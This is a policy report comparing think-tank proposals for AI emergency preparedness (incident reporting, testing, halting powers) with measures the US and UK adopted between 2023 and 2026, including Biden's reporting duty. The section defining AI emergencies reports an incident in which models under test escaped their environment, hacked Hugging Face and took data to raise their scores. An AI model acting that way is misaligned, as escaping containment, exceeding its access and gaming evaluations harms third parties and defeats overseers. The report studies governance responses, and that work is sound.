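# Which Think-Tank Proposals for AI Emergencies the US and UK Adopted, 2023 to 2026

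## How the two governments can act on AI emergencies

AI emergency preparedness is a government's ability to detect a fast-moving danger from AI, decide what to do and act in time. The idea borrows from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Wasil, Smith and colleagues applied it to the US federal government in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They noted that the National Preparedness Report, an official review of the country's readiness for disasters, left out AI.

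Between 2023 and 2026, think tanks in Washington and London published proposals for closing such gaps. They wanted companies to report dangerous events, governments to test new models and write response plans, and someone to have the legal power to halt a model. The US and the UK enacted some of these proposals, made others voluntary and ignored many. How long a measure lasted depended partly on the legal instrument behind it.

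### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a time-sensitive threat to the public or to national security that arises from an AI system. It may begin with the system itself or with a person who gets hold of it.

The first kind happened, on a small scale, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, and had placed them in an isolated environment with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the attack involved thousands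 of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Although no law required it to, OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

Many observers called the July incident a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a paper from the research institute RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), applies that term to situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The incident fits the first half of this definition well because oversight failed, even if the fault lay in ordinary security engineering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that an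 environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI.

The second half is harder to judge. The immediate damage was limited, so whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" depends on what one thinks the same behaviour would have done in a hospital or a power grid. Officials had no agreed way to settle this. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

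The other kind of emergency starts with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an American company stops work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work. The weakness this scenario relies on is real. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably keep out a government's hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports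 an incident in April 2026, less serious than a theft of weights, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

Loss of control and theft call for different government powers. If a model is slipping out of control, Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt its development within 48 hours, secure the weights and call in AI and national security experts. An order to halt does little about a stolen model, because the thief won't obey it and nobody can recall the copy. Governments can mostly help before a theft, by setting security rules for the company. Booth noted that, as of July 2026, no law governed the security of models that companies ran only internally.

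### The legal instruments

If a company does not agree to stop a model, report on it or secure it better, a government needs legal power to compel it. These powers differ in how quickly a government can use them and how easily someone else can undo them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | How fast | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months or years; weeks in a crisis | Congress, by a new statute; the courts, on constitutional grounds |
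| US executive order | The president alone | Days | Any later president; Congress, by statute; the courts |
| US agency rule | An agency, under a power in a statute | Often a year or more | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; the courts |
| US state law | A state's legislature and governor | Months | The state; Congress, by preemption; the courts |
| UK Act | Parliament, with royal assent | Months; days in a crisis | Parliament, by a new Act |
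| UK regulations | A minister, under a power in an Act | Weeks or months; hours under some emergency powers | The minister; Parliament; the courts |
| UK ministerial policy | A minister or the Cabinet | Days | The same minister or any successor |
| Voluntary agreement, in either country | A government body and a company | Days to months | Either side |

Congress is slow on most subjects for structural reasons. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, usually, 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. It expires if it hasn't passed by the end of the two-year Congress. Fear can speed up the process. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Once passed, a statute stays in force when the president changes, and repealing it requires getting another bill through the same process.

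An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over them. President Biden's order on AI of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose reporting duties on developers. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026 (Executive Order 14409) rules out any requirement that companies get government clearance for their models, but the law firm Linklaters (2026) warned clients not to rely on that either, since a president can revise or repeal an order "very easily at any time". Revoking an order doesn't necessarily remove what officials built while it was in force. The government's model-testing institute, founded under Biden, continued under another name after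 Trump revoked the order.

Agency rules sit between the two. An agency must normally publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons for its final text. It can skip the draft and comments if it shows "good cause", which an emergency might provide, but a court can disagree afterwards. Ambitious rules have also been harder to defend in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that regulated frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) under an old law that never mentions AI would take a considerable legal risk.

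In the US, individual states can in effect set rules for much of the American AI industry. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI companies to disclose the most serious safety incidents, and a company that does business in those states has to comply wherever its headquarters are. Congress can override such laws with federal law, which is called preemption. A president can't override them by executive order alone, but can send government lawyers to challenge a state's law in court.

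The British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so whether a bill passes depends less on bargaining than on whether ministers want it enough to give it parliamentary time. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them for good. When ministers are in a hurry, a bill can become law within a week of its introduction, as the Coronavirus Act 2020 did. British courts can't strike down an Act, but it's easier to reverse than an American statute because the next government with a majority can repeal it.

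Much of what an Act does may depend on regulations that ministers write later. For most regulations, either both Houses of Parliament must approve the text or each House has 40 days to reject it, and Parliament can rarely amend it. Some Acts, including the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the UK's general emergency law, let ministers make regulations first and seek approval afterwards. Courts can quash regulations that go beyond the powers Parliament granted in the parent Act.

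Ministerial policy places no legal duty on companies. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). To turn the request into a general duty on developers, he would need legislation such as the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024. The same announcement committed the government to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Once enacted, the bill would require essential services, data centres and others in its scope to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours.

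Voluntary agreements have given both governments more access to AI companies' systems than their weak legal force might suggest. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given American and British government researchers access to their models, their training data and their classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. A company can grant such access in weeks, while a law requiring it might take years. But a company might withhold access if it has something to hide or thinks a rival will get ahead. Wasil and colleagues worried that testers might never get reliable access to the most advanced models that companies use internally, which are the ones that matter in their loss-of-control scenario.

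### The agencies involved

The US Commerce Department mainly handles trade and industry, but it matters to AI because it administers export controls on advanced technology and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them.

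Two US security agencies have a growing role in AI emergencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It can issue binding directives, but only to federal civilian agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The June 2026 order gave the NSA the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" for a voluntary early-access scheme, using a classified test of cyber capabilities.

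Both agencies also publish warnings. In September 2026, they and the FBI accused six Chinese firms in a joint cybersecurity advisory of extracting the abilities of American models by querying them on a huge scale. The three agencies recommended countermeasures, but companies did not have to adopt them.

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for AI policy and would normally draft any AI bill. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within DSIT that ministers created without an Act of Parliament. Like CAISI, it needs companies' consent to test their models, but the prime minister listens to it. On 30 November 2026, Burnham read part of a letter from AISI's directors to a committee of MPs, in an exchange that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*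 (2026). The directors stressed their uncertainty but thought that if development continued on its current course, AI's abilities might exceed people's capacity to supervise it.

The Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments and runs the central response to national crises, including the meetings known as COBR. It would be responsible for an AI emergency that hit hospitals, banks and the electricity supply at once, since no single department could handle it. In November 2026, Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

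CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK have the staff who examine frontier models most closely, but neither can order a company to do anything. In the US, CISA can give orders, but only to government agencies, and the Commerce Department's strongest powers are over exports.

### Changes of government and policy since 2023

Instruments that a successor can cancel may not outlast the government that made them, and governments have changed often. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as UK prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*). He was the seventh prime minister in ten years, according to The Irish Times (2026, *After decade of chaos, UK’s ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham*). New leaders haven't always changed course. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited Rishi Sunak, an earlier Conservative prime minister, with founding AISI.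 The US changed course much more sharply in January 2025.

| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | UK | Sunak's Conservative government publishes a white paper that leaves AI to existing regulators |
| July 2023 | US | Biden's White House secures voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies |
| October 2023 | US | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | UK | Sunak hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches AISI |
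| July 2024 | UK | Labour wins the general election; Starmer becomes prime minister and promises law on the most powerful models |
| January 2025 | US | Trump returns to office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | UK | Starmer's government changes "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name |
| June 2025 | US | The Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI |
| July 2025 | US | Trump publishes an AI Action Plan that favours lighter regulation |
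| December 2025 | US | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| June 2026 | US | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early access to frontier models |
| July 2026 | UK | Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister |
| November 2026 | UK | Burnham calls for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI |

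## What the think tanks proposed and how adoption is scored

Four reports published between August 2023 and July 2025 contained proposals for several stages of an AI emergency, from the first warning to the response. More than a dozen others each dealt with one stage or one danger.

### The four broad reports

The British government received the first of these papers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, while it was preparing the Bletchley summit. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote it for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks. One of their main complaints was that officials couldn't see what AI companies were doing. They wanted developers to tell the government what each model was for, how much computing power and what data were used to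 train it, and how it scored on benchmarks. This information would be kept in a central register.

They also asked for impact assessments before release, monitoring afterwards and a systematic record of AI incidents. They were more tentative about enforcement, telling policymakers to "explore" licensing, registration and liability. They suggested starting with a register of who was training the most sophisticated language models, because a licensing regime could take many years to build. They did not recommend an emergency power to stop a model.

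Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) asked for far more in *Defense in Depth*. They worked at Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed American officials on AI. They wrote the plan under a State Department contract, though they state on the first page that the views are their own. Over thirteen months they spoke to more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies and AI labs.

The Gladstone Report's plan begins with steps the executive branch could take in one to three years. An AI Observatory would keep the government up to date on the field, and a task force would oversee interim safety rules for developers. Officials would also agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license advanced AI, and would define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. According to Mowshowitz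 (2024), who went through the full text in *On the Gladstone Report*, the government could suspend a company's licence, order it to halt certain capabilities or take precautions, and in the extreme case impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the government couldn't justify the order later.

The plan bases its thresholds on the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Emergency planners would say how much warning they need, and regulators would set thresholds to provide it. Harris and colleagues give an example in which nobody could train an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in less than 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions.

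The most controversial request was for Congress to outlaw training above a ceiling on computing power. Readers disagreed about what the example ceiling would prohibit. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* put it just above the level of GPT-4. Mowshowitz put it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half of one estimate for GPT-4, and thought the lowest realistic figure was a hundred times higher. Gladstone's side replied that all the numbers were illustrations. That's fair, but legislators deciding whether to support a ban will want to know whom it would affect, so the example was bound to be debated.

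Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the ban was "extremely unlikely to be adopted". American policy at the time used computing thresholds to trigger extra transparency rules, and Allen didn't expect Washington to turn those thresholds into limits without some outside shock.

Biden's order already required developers to report planned training runs and safety test results when Wasil and colleagues addressed the US federal government in July 2024. They looked for what this requirement would miss. A developer that noticed a dangerous capability during training, outside formal safety tests, didn't have to tell the government. Even if a warning reached a junior official, that person might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why it mattered.

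Many of their ten recommendations deal with those failures. They asked the government to interview staff at frontier companies regularly, run a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, place inspectors inside companies as the nuclear regulator does, and create an AI emergency preparedness unit. They also wanted the government to train officials, write response plans, rehearse them, decide which agency does what, protect model weights and set up channels for urgent messages to other countries.

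These ten recommendations are milder than the rest of the paper. They don't include the 48-hour order to halt a model, which comes from the loss-of-control scenario. They also don't include nationalising AI development, which Wasil and colleagues expect the US would do in that scenario. The paper argues that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is plausible for a hotline or a drill, but less plausible for an inspector who attends staff meetings.

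RAND's July 2025 report, by Somani and colleagues, is the only one of the four solely about loss of control. It divides the work between governments, developers and researchers. To improve detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for spotting it. Developers and researchers would build standard benchmarks, while governments would share information and track computing resources. For escalation, developers would write and rehearse protocols. Governments would "consider" mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and would give employees of AI companies protected ways to disclose dangers.

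Somani and colleagues leave containment mainly to developers, who would prepare fast, flexible measures. Governments would help secure model weights and algorithms and encourage a better safety culture. Of the four reports, only the Gladstone plan includes halting authority in its formal recommendations.

### Reports on one stage or one danger

The more specialised reports, in rough date order, are these:

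- CLTR called in 2024 for a UK system of incident reporting, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.
- CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, published a primer on AI catastrophes and urged the US and its allies to set up safeguards internationally.
- CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, combines mandatory and voluntary reports.
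- *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) gives companies 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate containment.
- FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, would enlarge CAISI to lead on extreme AI risks.
- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on RAND crisis exercises whose participants wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis hit.
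- CLTR warned in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker reported in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.
- CNAS (2025) asked Washington to get better at noticing AI risks, adapting policy and responding to incidents.
- Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* sorts loss of control by degree and suggests how governments and companies could prepare.
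- CETaS asked in February 2026 for severity thresholds for AI disinformation during a crisis, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).
- IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out five warning levels, starting at level 0 for normal operation.
- Chatham House (2026) argued that rivalry has made global coordination on AI close to impossible, and told states and companies to plan for the opening that a crisis might create.
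- Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures would make a catastrophe less likely.
- Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommended automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and escalating measures against a model that actively resists control.

### The seventeen scored items

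Many of these requests overlap, and some are too vague to check against a law. Seventeen are specific enough, and sixteen of those come from the four broad reports. The other is CLTR's 2025 request, which TIME described in a newsletter. It is the only British proposal on the list for halting a model.

Each request breaks down into elements, the parts a scorer looks for in an official text. When several reports make the same request, the table lists the one the elements come from.

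| No. | Mechanism | Request | Elements | Source and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting | Developers inform the government about their models | Purpose; training compute; benchmark results; training data | Janjeva and colleagues; UK |
| 2 | Reporting | Developers report dangers | Incidents; risks | Somani and colleagues; any |
| 3 | Reporting | Government learns from incidents | Systematic collection; analysis; circulation of findings | Janjeva and colleagues; UK |
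| 4 | Reporting | Insiders can raise the alarm | Hotline; trained staff; whistleblower protection | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 5 | Monitoring and early warning | Officials interview company staff | Regular schedule; questions on capabilities; on AI's use in research; on safety plans | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 6 | Monitoring and early warning | Resident inspectors | Presence inside companies; access to sensitive information; attendance at meetings | Wasil and colleagues; US |
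| 7 | Monitoring and early warning | Checks on frontier models | Assessment before release; monitoring after release; a role for industry and civil society in drafting | Janjeva and colleagues; UK |
| 8 | Monitoring and early warning | A standing watch on advanced AI | Observatory; agreed warning signs | Harris and colleagues; US |
| 9 | Monitoring and early warning | A common test for loss of control | Shared definition; detection criteria | Somani and colleagues; any |
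| 10 | Coordination | AI emergency unit | Forecasts of capabilities; coordination of departments; alerts to national security advisers | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 11 | Coordination | Response plans | Specific scenarios; triggers; guidance on first actions | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 12 | Coordination | Emergency drills | Regular exercises; revision of plans afterwards | Wasil and colleagues; US |
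| 13 | Coordination | Division of responsibility | A stated role for each agency | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 14 | Coordination | Links with other countries | Unofficial expert talks; agreed red lines; channel for urgent messages | Wasil and colleagues; US |
| 15 | Halting | Licensing | Rule-making agency; permission to train; permission to deploy; ceiling on training compute | Harris and colleagues; US |
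| 16 | Halting | Emergency powers | Suspension of licences; orders to halt capabilities or take precautions; general moratorium; right to sue for losses | Harris and colleagues; US |
| 17 | Halting | Emergency powers | Power to demand information; power to restrict public access to a model | CLTR, according to TIME; UK |

A scorer can compare a proposal with either government's measures. But a briefing for British ministers is weak evidence of why an American agency acted, so a match between one country's proposal and the other's measure is better evidence that an idea was popular than that a think tank influenced the government.

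The largest omission from the table is the protection of model weights, which both Wasil and colleagues and Somani and colleagues recommend. I left it out because security rules cover how companies prevent theft, but don't give the government a new way to notice an emergency, decide what to do or act. They also overlap with general cybersecurity law, and it would be hard to say which clauses of a cybersecurity statute count as adopting an AI proposal. As a result, a country could adopt all seventeen items and still be unprepared for a theft of model weights.

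The list also excludes export controls on chips, research funding, watermarks for AI-generated content, legal liability and treaties, because they affect risk over years and do little during an emergency. It excludes training for officials because nobody could say how much training would count as adoption. It also excludes requests that Somani and colleagues address only to developers.

### Legal force, course and match

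Each item's score has three parts. The first is legal force, meaning whether the measure is binding, voluntary, proposed (a bill or draft that isn't yet law) or absent. The second is the measure's course, meaning whether it was kept, weakened or revoked after its first official version. Bills that never pass aren't scored on this part. The third is the match, the share of the proposal's elements that appear in the official text. Legal force doesn't count as an element, because a voluntary scheme would then lose marks twice for the same thing.

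An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a think tank proposes a law on models that break out of their test environments. The proposal has five elements:

1. The developer reports the breakout to a named agency.
2. It does so within 24 hours.
3. The duty includes models that only the company's own staff can use.
4. The developer later explains the cause.
5. The agency warns other developers.

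The legislature passes a law that requires the report and the later explanation of the cause, but sets a 72-hour deadline, longer than the proposal's. Two years later it repeals the duty to explain the cause. If the scorer accepts the longer deadline, the original law matches three of the proposal's five parts (60%) and the amended law matches two (40%). The law's legal force is scored as "binding" throughout, and its course as "weakened".

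A second scorer could reasonably refuse to count the deadline, because a model that has broken out can do a great deal in two extra days. That scorer would give the original law 40% and the amended one 20%. Both scorers would still agree that the law was binding and that the legislature weakened it, so those parts of the score are more reliable than the percentage.

Someone else might find even 40% too generous. Companies often test models before the public can use them, so a law that leaves out internal models may miss most of the breakouts it was meant to catch, yet this omission counts as only one missing element in five. Weighting the elements would help only if scorers agreed on which ones matter most, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will probably disagree about that too. It's more useful to give the plain fraction and name the missing elements. Matches based on few elements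 need extra caution. Item 2 has only two, so its match can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Telling narrow measures from sweeping powers

Testing whether narrow measures did better requires defining "narrow" before looking at the results. Otherwise it's tempting to label measures narrow because they passed or sweeping because they failed. Four questions distinguish narrow measures from sweeping ones.

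| Question | Narrow answer | Sweeping answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | A class fixed in the text, such as developers above a stated size | Whomever officials decide to include |
| What must they do? | Supply information | Obey orders about training, release or use |
| What triggers it? | An event or number that an outsider could check | An official's judgement, for example that a model threatens national security |
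| How long does it last? | Until the company finishes a set task, or until a fixed date | Until an official decides to end it |

A measure counts as narrow if at least three of its answers are narrow, and as sweeping if at least three are sweeping, including the one on control over what companies do. Any other measure is mixed. The last question is about how long a company is bound, regardless of how long the statute lasts. A reporting law might stay in force for decades, but a company has met its obligation once it files the report.

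Under these rules, the emergency powers in the Gladstone plan count as sweeping. Its licensing scheme does too, because the agency would have indefinite control over what companies train and could move the computing threshold that triggers licensing, even though the threshold itself is exact. The proposal for resident inspectors counts as mixed. Inspectors would only gather information, but they could enter any company whose work affects national security, even without an incident, and stay as long as officials wanted.

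A power to halt AI models can also be narrow. For example, a law might specify which developers it covered and let officials stop a model for 48 hours only if it had copied itself outside its developer's network. That law would be narrow on all three questions. If halting powers were always broad, the claim that narrow measures did better would be almost the same as the claim that governments prefer reports to shutdowns.

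The test applies only to measures that affect companies. Items 3 and 8 to 14 are proposals for how the government should organise itself, which leaves nine items to compare. That is too few for statistical analysis, and one borderline case could change the result. Both of the clearly sweeping requests to Washington come from Gladstone's plan, so if neither succeeded, the reason might be the breadth of the powers requested or something else about the plan, such as its length, timing or discussion of extinction.

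### Why a match doesn't prove influence

A law can resemble a proposal that no legislator has read, partly because the same ideas reach officials by several routes, sometimes from the same people. Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone, two of the five people who wrote the August 2023 briefing, had proposed an information-sharing regime for the UK in June. In July, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had called for a national registry of large AI models in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Janjeva and colleagues cite both pieces. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* also asked for mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built. If a minister had adopted item 1 that autumn, any of these could have been the source.

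Shared models from other fields have a similar effect. Wasil and colleagues based their proposed inspectors on nuclear regulation and their proposed emergency unit on the White House office for pandemic preparedness. An official who had worked in either field might have had the same idea independently.

Publication dates can rule out some influence. Biden imposed the reporting duties in October 2023, so neither the Gladstone plan of February 2024 nor Wasil and colleagues' paper of July 2024 can have caused them. But people talk to officials long before they publish, so their ideas may still have had an influence. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone had been briefing the US government since 2021.

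Their contract, as reported by TIME, shows how hard it can be to tell who influenced whom. Officials at their early briefings tended to agree that the risks were significant but say that another department was responsible. In late 2021 the brothers found a State Department bureau that worked on the spread of dangerous weapons and also covered emerging technologies. After Gladstone briefed it, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, so officials were paying for advice from people who had helped persuade them they needed it. If the department had then carried out the plan, the match between proposal and policy would have been high, but the plan might have been little more than a record of what both sides already believed.

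Access to officials doesn't count as adoption either. In a press release from Gladstone AI, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, called the company "instrumental" in bringing the department's leaders up to speed on advanced AI. This is the company's own publicity, and even at face value it shows only that senior people listened, not what they did next.

Different think tanks' proposals can also share a funder. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a grant of $156,770 to CNAS to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. Grants like this are an ordinary way to pay for policy research and don't make the advice wrong, but if one funder supports several institutes, its priorities can look like expert consensus.

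Think tanks are often careful about claiming credit. After Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed its proposed centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, and recalled that the institute had earlier described the need for a "nervous system" for such threats inside government. IST called another part of the plan, on comparing how defence establishments adopt AI, "directly in line with" its own work. Neither claimed to have supplied the idea. The officials who drafted the plan had a well-known model for the centre, since American banks have shared information about cyber threats through a similar one since 1999.

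A clause that repeats a report's unusual wording, or an official who names the report as the source, would be more convincing evidence. The best evidence would be drafts of the same measure from before and after a think tank commented on it, but governments seldom publish early drafts.

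## The federal duty to report training runs and safety tests

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. The duty was about as narrow as a binding rule on AI companies can be, so its early end is some evidence against the idea that narrow measures did better.

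### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports on training runs and safety tests from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

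These companies had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include in their reports the results of any tests they had run of a model's capabilities related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. They didn't have to run such tests, so a company that tested less had less to disclose. The Commerce Department gained no power to delay a model's release.

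Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they weren't developing a model.

The duty was narrow by at least three of the four criteria that distinguish narrow measures from sweeping ones. It covered a defined class of companies, required only information from them, and was triggered by a numerical threshold. Whether it was narrow in duration is more debatable, since companies had to keep reporting for as long as they kept training large models.

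The idea had an obvious source inside the government, the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from seven companies in July 2023. The order codified them, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). The closest earlier think-tank proposal was Janjeva and colleagues' request that developers inform the British government about their models. The order covered two of the four items in that request, training compute and benchmark results, or only the first if red-teaming results don't count as benchmark results. It left out the model's purpose and training data.

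### What the threshold meant in chips and days

Biden set interim numerical thresholds, which Commerce could update, because it would be hard to know in advance whether an unfinished model would be dangerous. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times one estimate for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had fast links between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

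At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, the calculation is:

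days = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds per day)

| H100 chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 25,000 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

Few organisations could afford a training run that large in 2023. In September 2024, the Commerce Department still thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The biological threshold was much easier to reach. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would cross it in about three days.

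### Whether the Defense Production Act stretched that far

Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden used as the legal basis for the reporting duty. Roll Call noted that Trump used it when the COVID-19 pandemic began, to restrict exports of medical goods and increase production of essential supplies.

The relevant part of the Defense Production Act for AI reporting was section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these studies.

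BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) why national defence requires the government to know about a company's tests for self-replication. It said that makers of military equipment already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore has to know who is building such models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could disable them. It also has to know which dangerous capabilities developers have found, so that it can prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons.

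The White House gave a simpler reason. Its AI adviser Ben Buchanan wanted regulators "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). That is a good reason for a reporting duty, but it sounds more like product safety than defence production. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised the use of the Defense Production Act, contrasting a Cold War defence law with an order driven by wider worries, including discrimination and job losses.

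This objection would be strong against a licensing scheme, but it is weaker against a request for information. Section 705 is broadly worded, and a model's ability to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons plainly matters to national defence. The Act was a less secure basis for a permanent system. Commerce official Thea Kendler told senators at a July 2024 hearing that BIS's survey power would expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Katie Britt accused Biden of using the Act for partisan priorities. Her example was solar panels, but she might have objected to its use for AI as well.

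### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at Stanford University, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

Three days after the survey went out, the White House said in a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), that developers "now must share this information". This made the system sound more complete than it was, because Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis" and a single survey couldn't provide that. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described regular reporting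 as a new requirement and the survey as a pilot.

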